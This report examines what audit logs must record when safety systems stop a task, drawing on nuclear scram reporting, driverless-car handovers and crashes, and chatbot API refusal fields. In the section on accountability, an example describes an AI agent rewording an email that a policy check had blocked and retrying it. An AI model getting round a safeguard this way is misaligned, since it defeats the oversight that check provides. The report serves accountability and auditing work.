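# Audit Logs and Accountability When AI Systems Refuse or Shut Down

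## What a record of a refusal or shutdown can show

An audit log is a time-stamped record of events that software writes automatically while it runs, so that people can later establish what happened. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep such logs for many purposes, from billing to finding bugs. The logs are especially important when a system stops before doing what its user wanted, because there is little other evidence of what happened. In a refusal, an AI model declines a request, usually in the text of its answer. In a filter block, a separate safety program stops a request or an answer, whatever the model would have said. In a shutdown, a person or a program ends a running session, an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools), an account, a training run or a whole model. A system can also stop because of a fault, when something breaks and no safety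 mechanism has acted.

Different events that stop a task can look identical to the user. Suppose a developer asks an AI coding assistant to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. The assistant copies half of the tables and stops, and the screen shows one line saying that the task could not be completed. At least five different events would produce that line.

| What happened | Who or what acted | What the log would hold |
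|---|---|---|
| The model declined to copy a table of passwords | The model | Text of the answer, model version; no rule number, no error code |
| A filter found a live password in the assistant's script and blocked the script | The filter | Trigger, rule and version, score 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80 |
| An operator halted the session | A named person or account | Stop command, time, stated reason |
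| A filter mistook a dummy password in a test file for a live one | The filter | Trigger, rule and version, score 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80 |
| The server ran out of memory | No safety mechanism | Error code, time, last completed step; no rule, no score |

The entry for who or what acted distinguishes most of these cases, but the reader also needs the other fields. The trigger is the text, command or reading that set off the mechanism. The rule needs a version number because companies revise their rules, and a reader who has only the rule's name may test the event against wording that did not exist at the time. Many filters are classifiers, programs that score how likely each text is to be harmful and block any text that scores above a set threshold. A reader cannot interpret a score of 0.91 without knowing the threshold at the time. The model version matters because one version can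 refuse a request that the next version answers, so anyone who wants to repeat the event needs to know which version to run.

Timestamps show the order of events. If the operator's stop command came at 14:02:09 and the memory error at 14:02:11, a person probably halted a working system. If the error came first, the person was probably clearing up after a crash. The error code is the only positive evidence of a fault. Without it, an investigator has to infer the fault from the lack of entries for any other cause, which is equally consistent with a filter having acted without being logged.

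### Whether a mechanism acted, and whether it was right to act

The correct block and the mistaken one leave the same entries in the table. More detail about the filter's rule, version and score would not distinguish them, because the difference is whether the password opened anything. Someone has to look at the script and find out. That requires the triggering text or, preferably, the transcript, which is the full record of one AI session (inputs, outputs, tool use and any recorded reasoning).

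People who read logs often confuse whether a safety mechanism acted with whether it was right to act, meaning that the danger it guards against was present. A stop is justified if the mechanism acted and the danger was present, and spurious if the mechanism acted when the danger was absent. A missed stop occurs when the danger was present but the mechanism did not act. A fault is a separate case, in which the system halted without any safety mechanism acting.

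A fault can also conceal a missed stop. If the coding assistant had begun to delete customer tables just before the server ran out of memory, the log would show a crash and the company would have lost little, but the safeguard would have failed as completely as if the deletion had finished. A spurious stop does not always point to bad engineering. A filter that reads a script one line at a time may be unable to tell a dummy password from a live one, so its block can be spurious even if it was reasonable given the information available to the filter.

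The evidence for the two questions can also last for different lengths of time. A company might keep its event log for years but delete transcripts after thirty days. Once that retention period (the time for which a log must or may be kept) ends, an investigator can still prove that the filter acted but can't determine whether it should have. Missed stops are even harder to investigate because a mechanism that doesn't act usually doesn't log anything. People discover them through the harm they allowed or by reviewing records of sessions that had seemed normal.

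### Valid and invalid shutdowns in nuclear reporting

US nuclear regulation makes this distinction in detail. A reactor protection system monitors a plant's instruments. If a reading crosses a set limit, the system drives the control rods into the core and ends the chain reaction, which engineers call a scram or a trip. In 1983, partly in response to the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its rules on which events a plant must report and how fast. The new rules took effect in January 1984 and remain in force, much amended, as sections 50.72 and 50.73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR).

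The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022, last revised in January 2013) define a valid signal as one that arises from actual plant conditions that meet the requirements for starting the safety system. A valid actuation results from such a signal or from a person's intentional command. All other actuations are invalid.

The guidance gives examples that show how narrow the test is. In one, a technician caused a short circuit during a calibration, an essential electrical bus lost power, and an emergency diesel generator started. The actuation was valid because the bus really had lost power, even though human error was the cause. In another, a maintenance crew had fitted a jumper wire to prevent unwanted actuations, but the wire lost contact and several valves closed. That actuation was invalid because no plant condition had required it.

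The terms "valid" and "invalid" are close in meaning to "justified" and "spurious", but they are not equivalent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* describes a plant whose operators manually tripped the reactor at 25 percent power because an instrument indicated a loss of condenser vacuum. A faulty pressure switch apparently caused the reading. Since the operators acted intentionally, the trip counts as valid under the NRC's definition, even if the vacuum was never lost. Validity depends on where the command came from, so finding out whether the danger existed requires a separate examination of the switch.

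The reporting deadlines follow this scheme in part. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), gives a plant four hours to notify the NRC if the protection system actuates while the reactor is critical, meaning that its chain reaction sustains itself. The rule covers invalid actuations but exempts those that are part of a pre-planned sequence. The plant has eight hours to report a valid actuation of other listed safety systems, including emergency core cooling, auxiliary feedwater and emergency diesel generators. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* also requires a written report within 60 days, including for most invalid actuations. The plant may report an invalid actuation by telephone instead, unless the protection system actuated while the reactor was critical.

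NRC guidance bases the duty to report safety system activations on two premises: the systems should work when called upon, and they should not be called upon frequently or unnecessarily. A spurious scram is evidence about the second premise. The rules also cover safety systems that fail to act. The four-hour reporting duty covers an event that "should have resulted" in a discharge of emergency cooling water, such as when an operator locks out all the pumps after a valid signal. The guidance also describes a plant that had to report that its cooling system exceeded its pressure limit twice during a startup because the system meant to relieve the pressure never operated. One part was out for maintenance, a pressure transmitter was isolated, and a component in the remaining circuit had failed.

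The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 30, 2024* (2024) describes a reactor at 94 percent power that tripped automatically at 16:41 after an electrical problem tripped the turbine. The plant cited the four-hour rule for the scram and the eight-hour rule for a valid actuation of auxiliary feedwater, and added that all systems had responded normally. This first report establishes what acted, when, and the immediate trigger. The cause of the electrical problem belongs in the 60-day report. The eCFR text requires that report to cover plant conditions beforehand, dates and approximate times, the known cause of each failure, the safety responses that started automatically and those that people started, and the planned corrections. It must also be clear to a reader who knows reactors but not that plant.

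The plant classifies the event first, and the NRC can overrule it. At one boiling-water reactor, both recirculation pumps tripped and the staff scrammed the reactor, as a written procedure required. The operating company reported the scram, then withdrew the report because it believed none was required. NRC staff reviewed the case and decided the scram was reportable because the loss of the pumps was unplanned, even though the procedure already existed. The NRC could correct the classification because the record described the sequence of events as well as the company's label for it.

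The NRC has since relaxed its enforcement of the telephone duties. In February 2026, Bo Pham, acting director of its Office of Enforcement, announced that the agency would not cite plants for missing certain non-emergency notifications. Pham (2026), *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, includes in this group the eight-hour report of valid actuations, the report of emergency cooling that did or should have discharged, and the report of conditions that could have kept a safety system from doing its job. The last two are the prompt notifications that best capture missed stops. The four-hour report of a critical scram is not on the list, so plants can still be cited for missing it. Pham reasoned that dropping the listed reports would save industry and the regulator money without harming safety. The memorandum does not change the 60-day written reports.

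Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial plants, also keeps the four-hour scram report (eCFR). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) dates the NRC's publication of Part 53 to March 2026. Pham's discretion ends no later than 23 November 2026, and the Alliance expects the next final rules on reactor oversight in February and March 2027. Plants may therefore have to meet the full notification duty again for a few months.

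Besides reading individual reports, the NRC counts scrams. The indicator, as the *Archived FAQs* (2007) on the agency's performance measures define it, is the number of unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters, manual and automatic, while the reactor was critical, per 7,000 hours. With N scrams in T critical hours, the value is

7,000 × N / T

A reactor that scrammed twice in 8,000 critical hours would therefore score 1.75 scrams per 7,000 critical hours. Since 7,000 hours is about 80 percent of a year, the score is roughly a yearly rate for a plant that runs most of the time.

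The count has had critics since its first year. Some industry representatives told the agency that including manual scrams could send the wrong message, according to a 2000 NRC notice. An operator who knows that a manual scram will count against the plant has a reason to hesitate before pressing the button. The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, and a six-month pilot test began in October 2000, according to another NRC notice. The NRC kept the original measure. Its inspection manual still listed unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours in November 2007 (NRC, 2007), and the definition in that year's FAQs still included manual scrams.

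Those FAQs also record a dispute in which the utility PSEG argued that one of its scrams should not count, because a dropped control rod had made the reactor subcritical before the trip. The dispute could be settled only with a record that had reliable times, because it depended on the reactor's state at one moment.

The indicator counts justified and spurious scrams together and leaves out cases where the reactor should have stopped but didn't. A falling number could mean that the plant has had fewer problems or that its protection system has become less sensitive. A count of refusals or filter blocks at an AI company would be ambiguous for the same reason.

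### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nuclear plants report in a form their regulator prescribed, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to log. This raises the question of what a log must contain before anyone can use it to hold a company to account. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often blur. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

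On their account, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts: the action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied, who or what was responsible, and how well the record was protected. In their example of missing context, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent then changed the text and obtained a person's approval. Without the entry for the block, an auditor cannot tell whether the email went out without incident or was a retry that got around the rule.

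Nian and colleagues also prove a small proposition about missing fields. If every relevant log entry lacks a field needed to decide a machine-checkable policy, the policy is undecidable from the record, a third outcome besides "comply" and "violate". Suppose the coding assistant's maker promises to block only under rules that its safety team has approved, with each version approved separately. If the log never records the rule's version, even a million entries will not show whether the company kept the promise. They concede that the result is not deep, but it means that the choice of log fields, which an engineer usually makes before launch, determines which questions anyone can answer later.

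The paper's central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is partly true by definition, since the paper defines accountability by what an auditor can determine from the record. Courts and inquiries also use witnesses, emails and other people's files, and the paper's own experiments recovered some information about responsibility where ordinary logs were missing. The framework also covers only structural policies, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. Whether a filter was right to flag a script as dangerous is seldom a question of structural policy. Even if a log met all five of the paper's conditions, a person would still have to read the script to tell whether the stop was justified.

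### Hash chaining

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained; and digitally signed. Hash chaining is a common way to make a log tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes or deletions. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

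A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, any change gives a different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a string. In a chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry together with the hash before it. Take three entries from the coding assistant's session, and write H for the hash function:

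- Entry 1: "14:02:07, request received, session 88". Its hash is h1 = H(entry 1).
- Entry 2: "14:02:09, filter block, rule 12, version 3, score 0.91". Its hash is h2 = H(entry 2 + h1).
- Entry 3: "14:02:10, session 88 closed". Its hash is h3 = H(entry 3 + h2).

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to "server error, out of memory" to disguise the block as a crash. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a second hash that doesn't match the stored h2. If the employee has also replaced the stored h2, the mismatch appears at h3 instead, because h3 was computed from the original h2. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch.

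The employee could also recompute every hash from the altered entry to the end, which would make the falsified chain consistent. A copy of h3 held by someone else would reveal the change, because the rewritten chain ends in a different value. The same copy would also show that the last entries had been deleted, which checking the chain alone would miss because a shortened chain is still valid. A digital signature lets outsiders verify the log without relying on the original system, but if the company under suspicion holds the signing key, it can rewrite the entries and sign them again.

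No version of the method can detect an event that never entered the log. If the filter blocked the script and the software failed to write entry 2, the chain runs from the request straight to the closing of the session, and every hash is correct. The method also protects an entry that was false when written just as well as a true one. Nian and colleagues' measure of how much of a run a log covers has a related problem, because it does not distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred unrecorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the beginning and end of each phase may be needed, but leave the problem open.

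A completeness check can catch some missing records by testing that every logged request has exactly one logged outcome. Some proposed record formats for refusals pair requests with outcomes for this purpose. In the example, the check would flag the request at 14:02:07 because it has no logged outcome. If the software had also failed to log the request, the check would miss the problem, and only a record kept elsewhere, such as the developer's own copy of the session, would show that anything had stopped.

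## Driverless cars: records of when the system switched itself off

A disengagement is the moment when an automated driving system stops driving and control returns to a person. The driver can cause one by braking, turning the wheel or pressing a button. The system can also disengage itself, for instance when it reaches a road it was not designed for or when a sensor fails. Engineers plan for most of these handovers, so a disengagement is often a safeguard working as intended. It also determines whether the car's log lists the software or the human as the driver at the time of a crash.

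A log that records only whether the system was active at impact can mislead investigators. Suppose a car steering itself along a motorway approaches a parked fire engine. The software gives up control at 17:30:10.2, and the car hits the fire engine at 17:30:11.0. The log entry for whether the system was active at impact will read "no". That entry is accurate, and a hash chain would protect it against undetected changes. But anyone who relied on it would blame the driver, who had 0.8 seconds to act, for a speed and lane that the software had chosen. To judge the handover, an investigator needs to know when it happened, what prompted it and how much warning the driver had.

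### Tesla's Autopilot and the 30-second rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, found late handovers of this kind when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, so it can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The agency opened the investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In these crashes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than one second before the first impact.

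Futurism reported the finding without the words "on average", which changes its meaning. If four crashes had handovers 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 3.2 seconds before impact, the average would be 0.9 seconds, even though one driver had more than three seconds. NHTSA's summary gives no reasons for the handovers. Automatic emergency braking, a separate safety function, intervened in about half of the crashes, and some drivers may have grabbed the wheel at the last moment. The finding therefore does not establish that Tesla built Autopilot to switch off to escape blame. Futurism concluded only that the finding casts doubt on crash reports that seem to exonerate Autopilot. That conclusion is sound, because Autopilot can be off at impact even if it was driving the car until less than a second before.

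Where video existed, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes for which NHTSA had further forensic data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no visual or audible alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use. The hands-on-wheel data shows that drivers had satisfied Tesla's check, but it is weak evidence that they were watching the road. In a later analysis from the same investigation, NHTSA used crash recorders and vehicle logs to identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

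Good records were scarcer than these figures suggest. The agency closely examined 106 other Autopilot crashes, but only 43 had detailed car logs and enough additional information to check where the driver's hands had been.

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, named companies must report certain crashes if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, even if it was off at impact. In the fire engine example, the manufacturer would have to report the crash despite the "no" in the log. The order covers Level 2 systems and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which can do all of the driving under at least some conditions.

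The agency has amended the order three times. The second amendment added a definition of "engaged", as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explained. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and keeps that definition broad. A system counts as engaged, and the rule applies, even if the system rejected or aborted the driver's attempt to switch it on in the 30 seconds before a crash.

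Companies must report a crash within five calendar days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes that require a tow truck, and companies report less serious crashes monthly. A company counts as having learned of a crash once it receives an allegation of one, even an unverified one. Late or untruthful reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reporting order runs for three years from 24 April 2025.

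In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it would keep the order in its current form and planned to make it a permanent regulation. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) defends the 30-second threshold because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about who is in control. Changing the threshold would also make it harder to compare new reports with old ones. The threshold is still a convention, and it catches both handovers that leave the driver no time and some crashes in which a person had been driving competently for 25 seconds. A report under the rule is therefore a reason to examine a crash but does not establish what caused it.

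Some commenters wanted independent checks on what companies report. NHTSA declined, and it treated third-party verification gates and cryptographic audit ledgers as design standards outside the scope of incident reporting. It argued that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints. It also declined to require reports of near-misses or of automated interventions that successfully avoided an impact. Because the federal data therefore includes almost nothing about safeguards that worked, nobody can use it to calculate how often an automated stop succeeds.

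### What UN Regulation 157 makes a car store

The American order governs what companies report after a crash and lets them design the car's own log. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, regulates the log itself. Its *UN Regulation No 157* came into force on 22 January 2021 and sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver. Each approved car must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, a log of when control passed between the driver and the system or something went wrong.

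The original text lists the events that the log must hold. The main ones are these:

| Stored event | Reasons the entry can give | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | None needed | The system began to drive |
| Deactivation | Driver used the off switch, or overrode the system with the steering, or with the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel | A person took control |
| Transition demand (a request that the driver take over) | Planned event; unplanned event; driver unavailable; driver absent or unbelted; driver's use of the brake or accelerator; system failure | A designed handover, which a fault may have prompted |
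| Emergency manoeuvre, start and end | None needed | A designed reaction to an imminent collision |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | None needed | A designed stop, usually because nobody took over |
| Severe failure | Separate entries for the lane-keeping system and for the vehicle | A fault |

The car must also record any detected collision, any trigger of its crash recorder and any moment when the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input. Each entry includes the date, the time and, where the list provides for one, the reason. The software version in use at the time must also be identifiable.

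The reason codes distinguish a designed stop from a fault, even when the fault causes the stop. If a radar failed on the motorway, the log would record a transition demand with the reason "system failure" and, if the driver did not respond, a second entry for the minimum risk manoeuvre. An investigator could tell from these entries that a part broke and the safeguard then activated. If the driver had fallen asleep instead, the first entry would give the reason as "driver unavailable" and the second would be the same.

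The regulation also requires the system to keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond to a request to take over. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before starting the minimum risk manoeuvre. If an approved car's log showed that the system had stopped driving less than a second before impact, it should therefore also show a driver's override or a severe failure. Timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, which is too coarse to separate a handover from an impact 0.8 seconds later, so the regulation requires entries with the same timestamp to preserve their order.

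The codes identify what prompted the stop but not whether it was justified, as with valid and invalid actuations in a nuclear plant. If a camera mistakes sunglasses for closed eyes, the log will still record "driver unavailable". If the car swerves to avoid a shadow, the log will record the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre. Only sensor data or video, which the list of events does not include, would reveal the mistake.

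This gap partly reflects the purpose of the log. At a UNECE working party, the group responsible for the rules explained that the stored data was meant to help evaluate safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control. The working party agreed that people might use the data to settle liability, but that this was not the primary goal. The log covers more than a conventional crash recorder. According to the British transport research company TRL, a conventional recorder typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. It may save nothing when the car hits a pedestrian.

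Investigators also need to retrieve the data before the car overwrites it. In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers how to download the log and how long the car keeps it.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Even a full log is of little use to a regulator who is not told what is in it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the event as a side-impact collision. The taxi then began to pull over, a response designed to get it out of traffic after a crash, while she was pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

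This could happen without any part failing, because the software carried out the manoeuvre designed for the type of collision it had inferred. A log limited to event codes could have shown a detected side impact followed by a pullover, which would look like a safeguard working correctly. In this report's terms, the pullover was spurious and there was also a missed stop, because the car should have stayed where it was. Both findings depended on the video and a reconstruction of the woman's position.

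Cruise had that evidence. On 3 October its staff met several regulators and city officials and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the car pulling forward after the impact. The staff "did not verbally point out these facts", even though poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some of the meetings and kept some officials from seeing the manoeuvre. That was the finding of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

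The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, gave a different account of its meeting with Cruise. According to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the DMV claimed that Cruise had shown it a video of the accident that did not include the dragging, and had not disclosed that the car moved again after its first stop. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In both accounts, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the DMV. Both could be true if the video cut out during the meeting, but a record of what was displayed would have settled the matter better than anyone's recollection.

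Quinn Emanuel's report came out in January 2024. According to Cruise's summary, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed over 200,000 documents, and found that the evidence to date did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the oral briefings of 3 October. But the report harshly criticized the company's judgment and called the DMV's suspension a self-inflicted wound. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions to a "myopic" concern with correcting early press stories that blamed the Cruise car for the original collision. Cruise never updated its press statement after it learned of the dragging.

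The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's and almost all communication between the two companies. Smith also noted that Cruise did mention the pullover and the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. The omission at the federal level was therefore temporary, but it lasted while officials were deciding how to respond.

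Three authorities penalised Cruise for information it had omitted. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, had ordered the company to explain itself. Cruise offered the commission a settlement in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024), and the eventual penalty was $112,500. Under a September 2024 consent order, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its early reports under the Standing General Order had omitted the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

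Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent concerned the oral briefings, while the prosecutors' case rested on a written report, so the admission does not directly contradict the finding. It weakens NHTSA's case against independent verification, because the false account reached the agency through the reports that it prefers not to verify. However, other sources exposed the omission within weeks, which is how the agency says its system should work. The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a GM subsidiary, but Cruise had to stop its driverless service in the state when it lost its permits.

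### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla maintained for years in *Benavides v. Tesla* that it did not have the evidence, whereas Cruise had its evidence but failed to explain it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026).

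The disputed record was a package of video and driving data that the car had saved when it crashed. Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and Tesla did not produce the package. The plaintiffs then obtained the car's Autopilot computer, and their specialist recovered the data from its memory. Traces on the computer indicated that the car had sent the package to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. Deleting a file often removes only the reference to it, so the contents can survive until the computer overwrites them.

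After seeing the evidence, Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Whether or not that is true, the plaintiffs could test Tesla's statement only because the computer had survived and someone outside the company knew how to read it. An outside record of uploads, checked against the files on Tesla's servers, would have raised the question in 2019.

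The parties disagreed about who had been driving. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the obstacle ahead and given no urgent warning, which would make this a missed stop. Both claims can be true, since a log can show that a driver's foot overrode the cruise control and also that the system registered a hazard without alerting him. The jury had to decide how much responsibility each fact carried.

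In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Juries do not publish their reasoning, so it is unclear how much the recovered data mattered compared with, for example, evidence of how Tesla described Autopilot to buyers.

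Tesla may owe less even if it loses its appeal. According to Michigan Public (2025), the company says a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it owes. Tesla's share of those is $43 million, so the cap would be $129 million and Tesla would owe $172 million in total. The plaintiffs say the cap is based on all the compensatory damages, including McGee's share. Those came to $129 million, so the cap would be $387 million and the $200 million punitive award would stand.

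Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and the case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which three other business groups joined, supports reversal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award.

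The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

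### California's disengagement reports

Only a small fraction of disengagements become public through crashes and lawsuits. Since 2014, California has required companies that test autonomous vehicles to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. According to the California DMV, test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on public roads in the twelve months to 30 November 2025.

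Journalists and investors have often used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, which gives companies a reason to record fewer disengagements. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and reports 50 disengagements, or one every 2,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait, classifies many takeovers as routine and reports five, or one every 20,000 miles. The second company looks ten times better, although its cars may be no safer and its testing may be more dangerous. A company can also improve its score by driving on empty roads. Nuclear operators saw a similar incentive in counting manual scrams, but a reactor trip is hard to reclassify, whereas a safety driver's reason for taking over is partly a matter of opinion.

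Like the scram count, a disengagement count includes both justified and needless stops, but it also includes software crashes. Cars without a safety driver present a further difficulty, because nobody is in the seat to take control. When a driverless taxi can't continue, it usually stops where it is, and the main consequence may be a blocked street.

California's new rules, which the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, address some of these problems. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists new safety measures that companies must report, including system failures, vehicle immobilisations and hard-braking events, as well as more collision data and miles travelled. During the drafting, some commenters favoured reporting system failures "in lieu of disengagements", and the DMV added a definition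 of a failure that affects the system's performance of the driving task. In the industry's standard vocabulary, such a failure is a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving.

Separate categories make it easier to distinguish a fault from a designed stop. A taxi whose radar breaks would count as a system failure. A taxi that stops in a junction because it cannot interpret a police officer's gestures may not have malfunctioned, but it would count as an immobilisation. Companies also have less discretion over hard braking, since instruments can measure how sharply a car slows. However, the figure does not distinguish braking for a child from braking for a plastic bag. Regulators can use the mileage data to calculate rates. The system-failure category is the weak point, because the company decides whether its software malfunctioned or met a situation beyond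 its design, and it still has an incentive to choose the more flattering label.

The rules also let the state gather evidence without waiting for a company to report it. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour, and it can restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or driving conditions without suspending its permit. The failures a company must report depend on its type of permit and whether the car needs a driver. Some provisions applied immediately and others take effect in stages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, so there is not yet a full year of data under the new measures.

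## Chatbots and their programming interfaces: how a refusal is signalled

California now asks car companies to report malfunctions separately from other stops. A company that sells access to a chatbot has to make a similar distinction within seconds whenever an answer ends early, and it mostly chooses the categories itself.

Most businesses reach a chatbot through an application programming interface (API). The developer's program sends a request, and the provider's server returns an answer with labelled fields that describe how the answer ended. The response also includes an HTTP status code, a three-digit number that reports success or failure. A code of 200 means the server handled the request. Codes in the 400s usually indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s a server failure. A developer who saves these responses has an independent log of what the provider's safeguards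 did, but the log contains only the details the provider chose to send.

### What the developer receives

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for `stop_reason`, the field that records why a Claude model stopped writing. OpenAI's *Chat* lists five for the equivalent field, `finish_reason`. OpenAI's other main interface, Responses, has a status, an error object and a field for the reason an answer is incomplete.

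| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI | Could it pass for a normal answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined in its own words | Ordinary text | Text in a `refusal` field, or ordinary text with the finish reason "stop" | Yes, if it is ordinary text |
| A filter blocked the request or the answer | HTTP 200, stop reason "refusal", usually with a policy category | "content_filter"; for some cybersecurity blocks, an error with the code "cyber_policy" | Yes, to software that checks only for errors |
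| The answer reached a length limit | "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" | "length" or "max_output_tokens" | Yes, until the text breaks off |
| The server failed | HTTP 500 | An error object | No |
| Another model answered a flagged request | HTTP 200, usually "end_turn", the other model's name | Status "completed", the other model's name | Yes |

Anthropic's label "refusal" can mislead because it normally means that a filter blocked the exchange. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. When a classifier intervenes, the response has the stop reason "refusal". When the input fails a validation or copyright check, the server returns a 400 error. When the model itself declines, the developer receives a standard text response. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its model-testing software, Inspect, records the classifier's intervention as "content_filter".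 Anyone comparing an Inspect log with Anthropic's original response therefore needs to know that the two labels describe the same event.

When a classifier blocks a request, the response includes more detail than the bare refusal label. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes five policy categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else. The category stays empty if the block fits none of them. The response also includes a short explanation, but Anthropic warns developers not to build software that depends on its wording, which can change. There is no field for the classifier's version, its score or the threshold. A developer can therefore tell that a filter acted and roughly why, but not whether the request only just exceeded the threshold or would have passed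 a week earlier.

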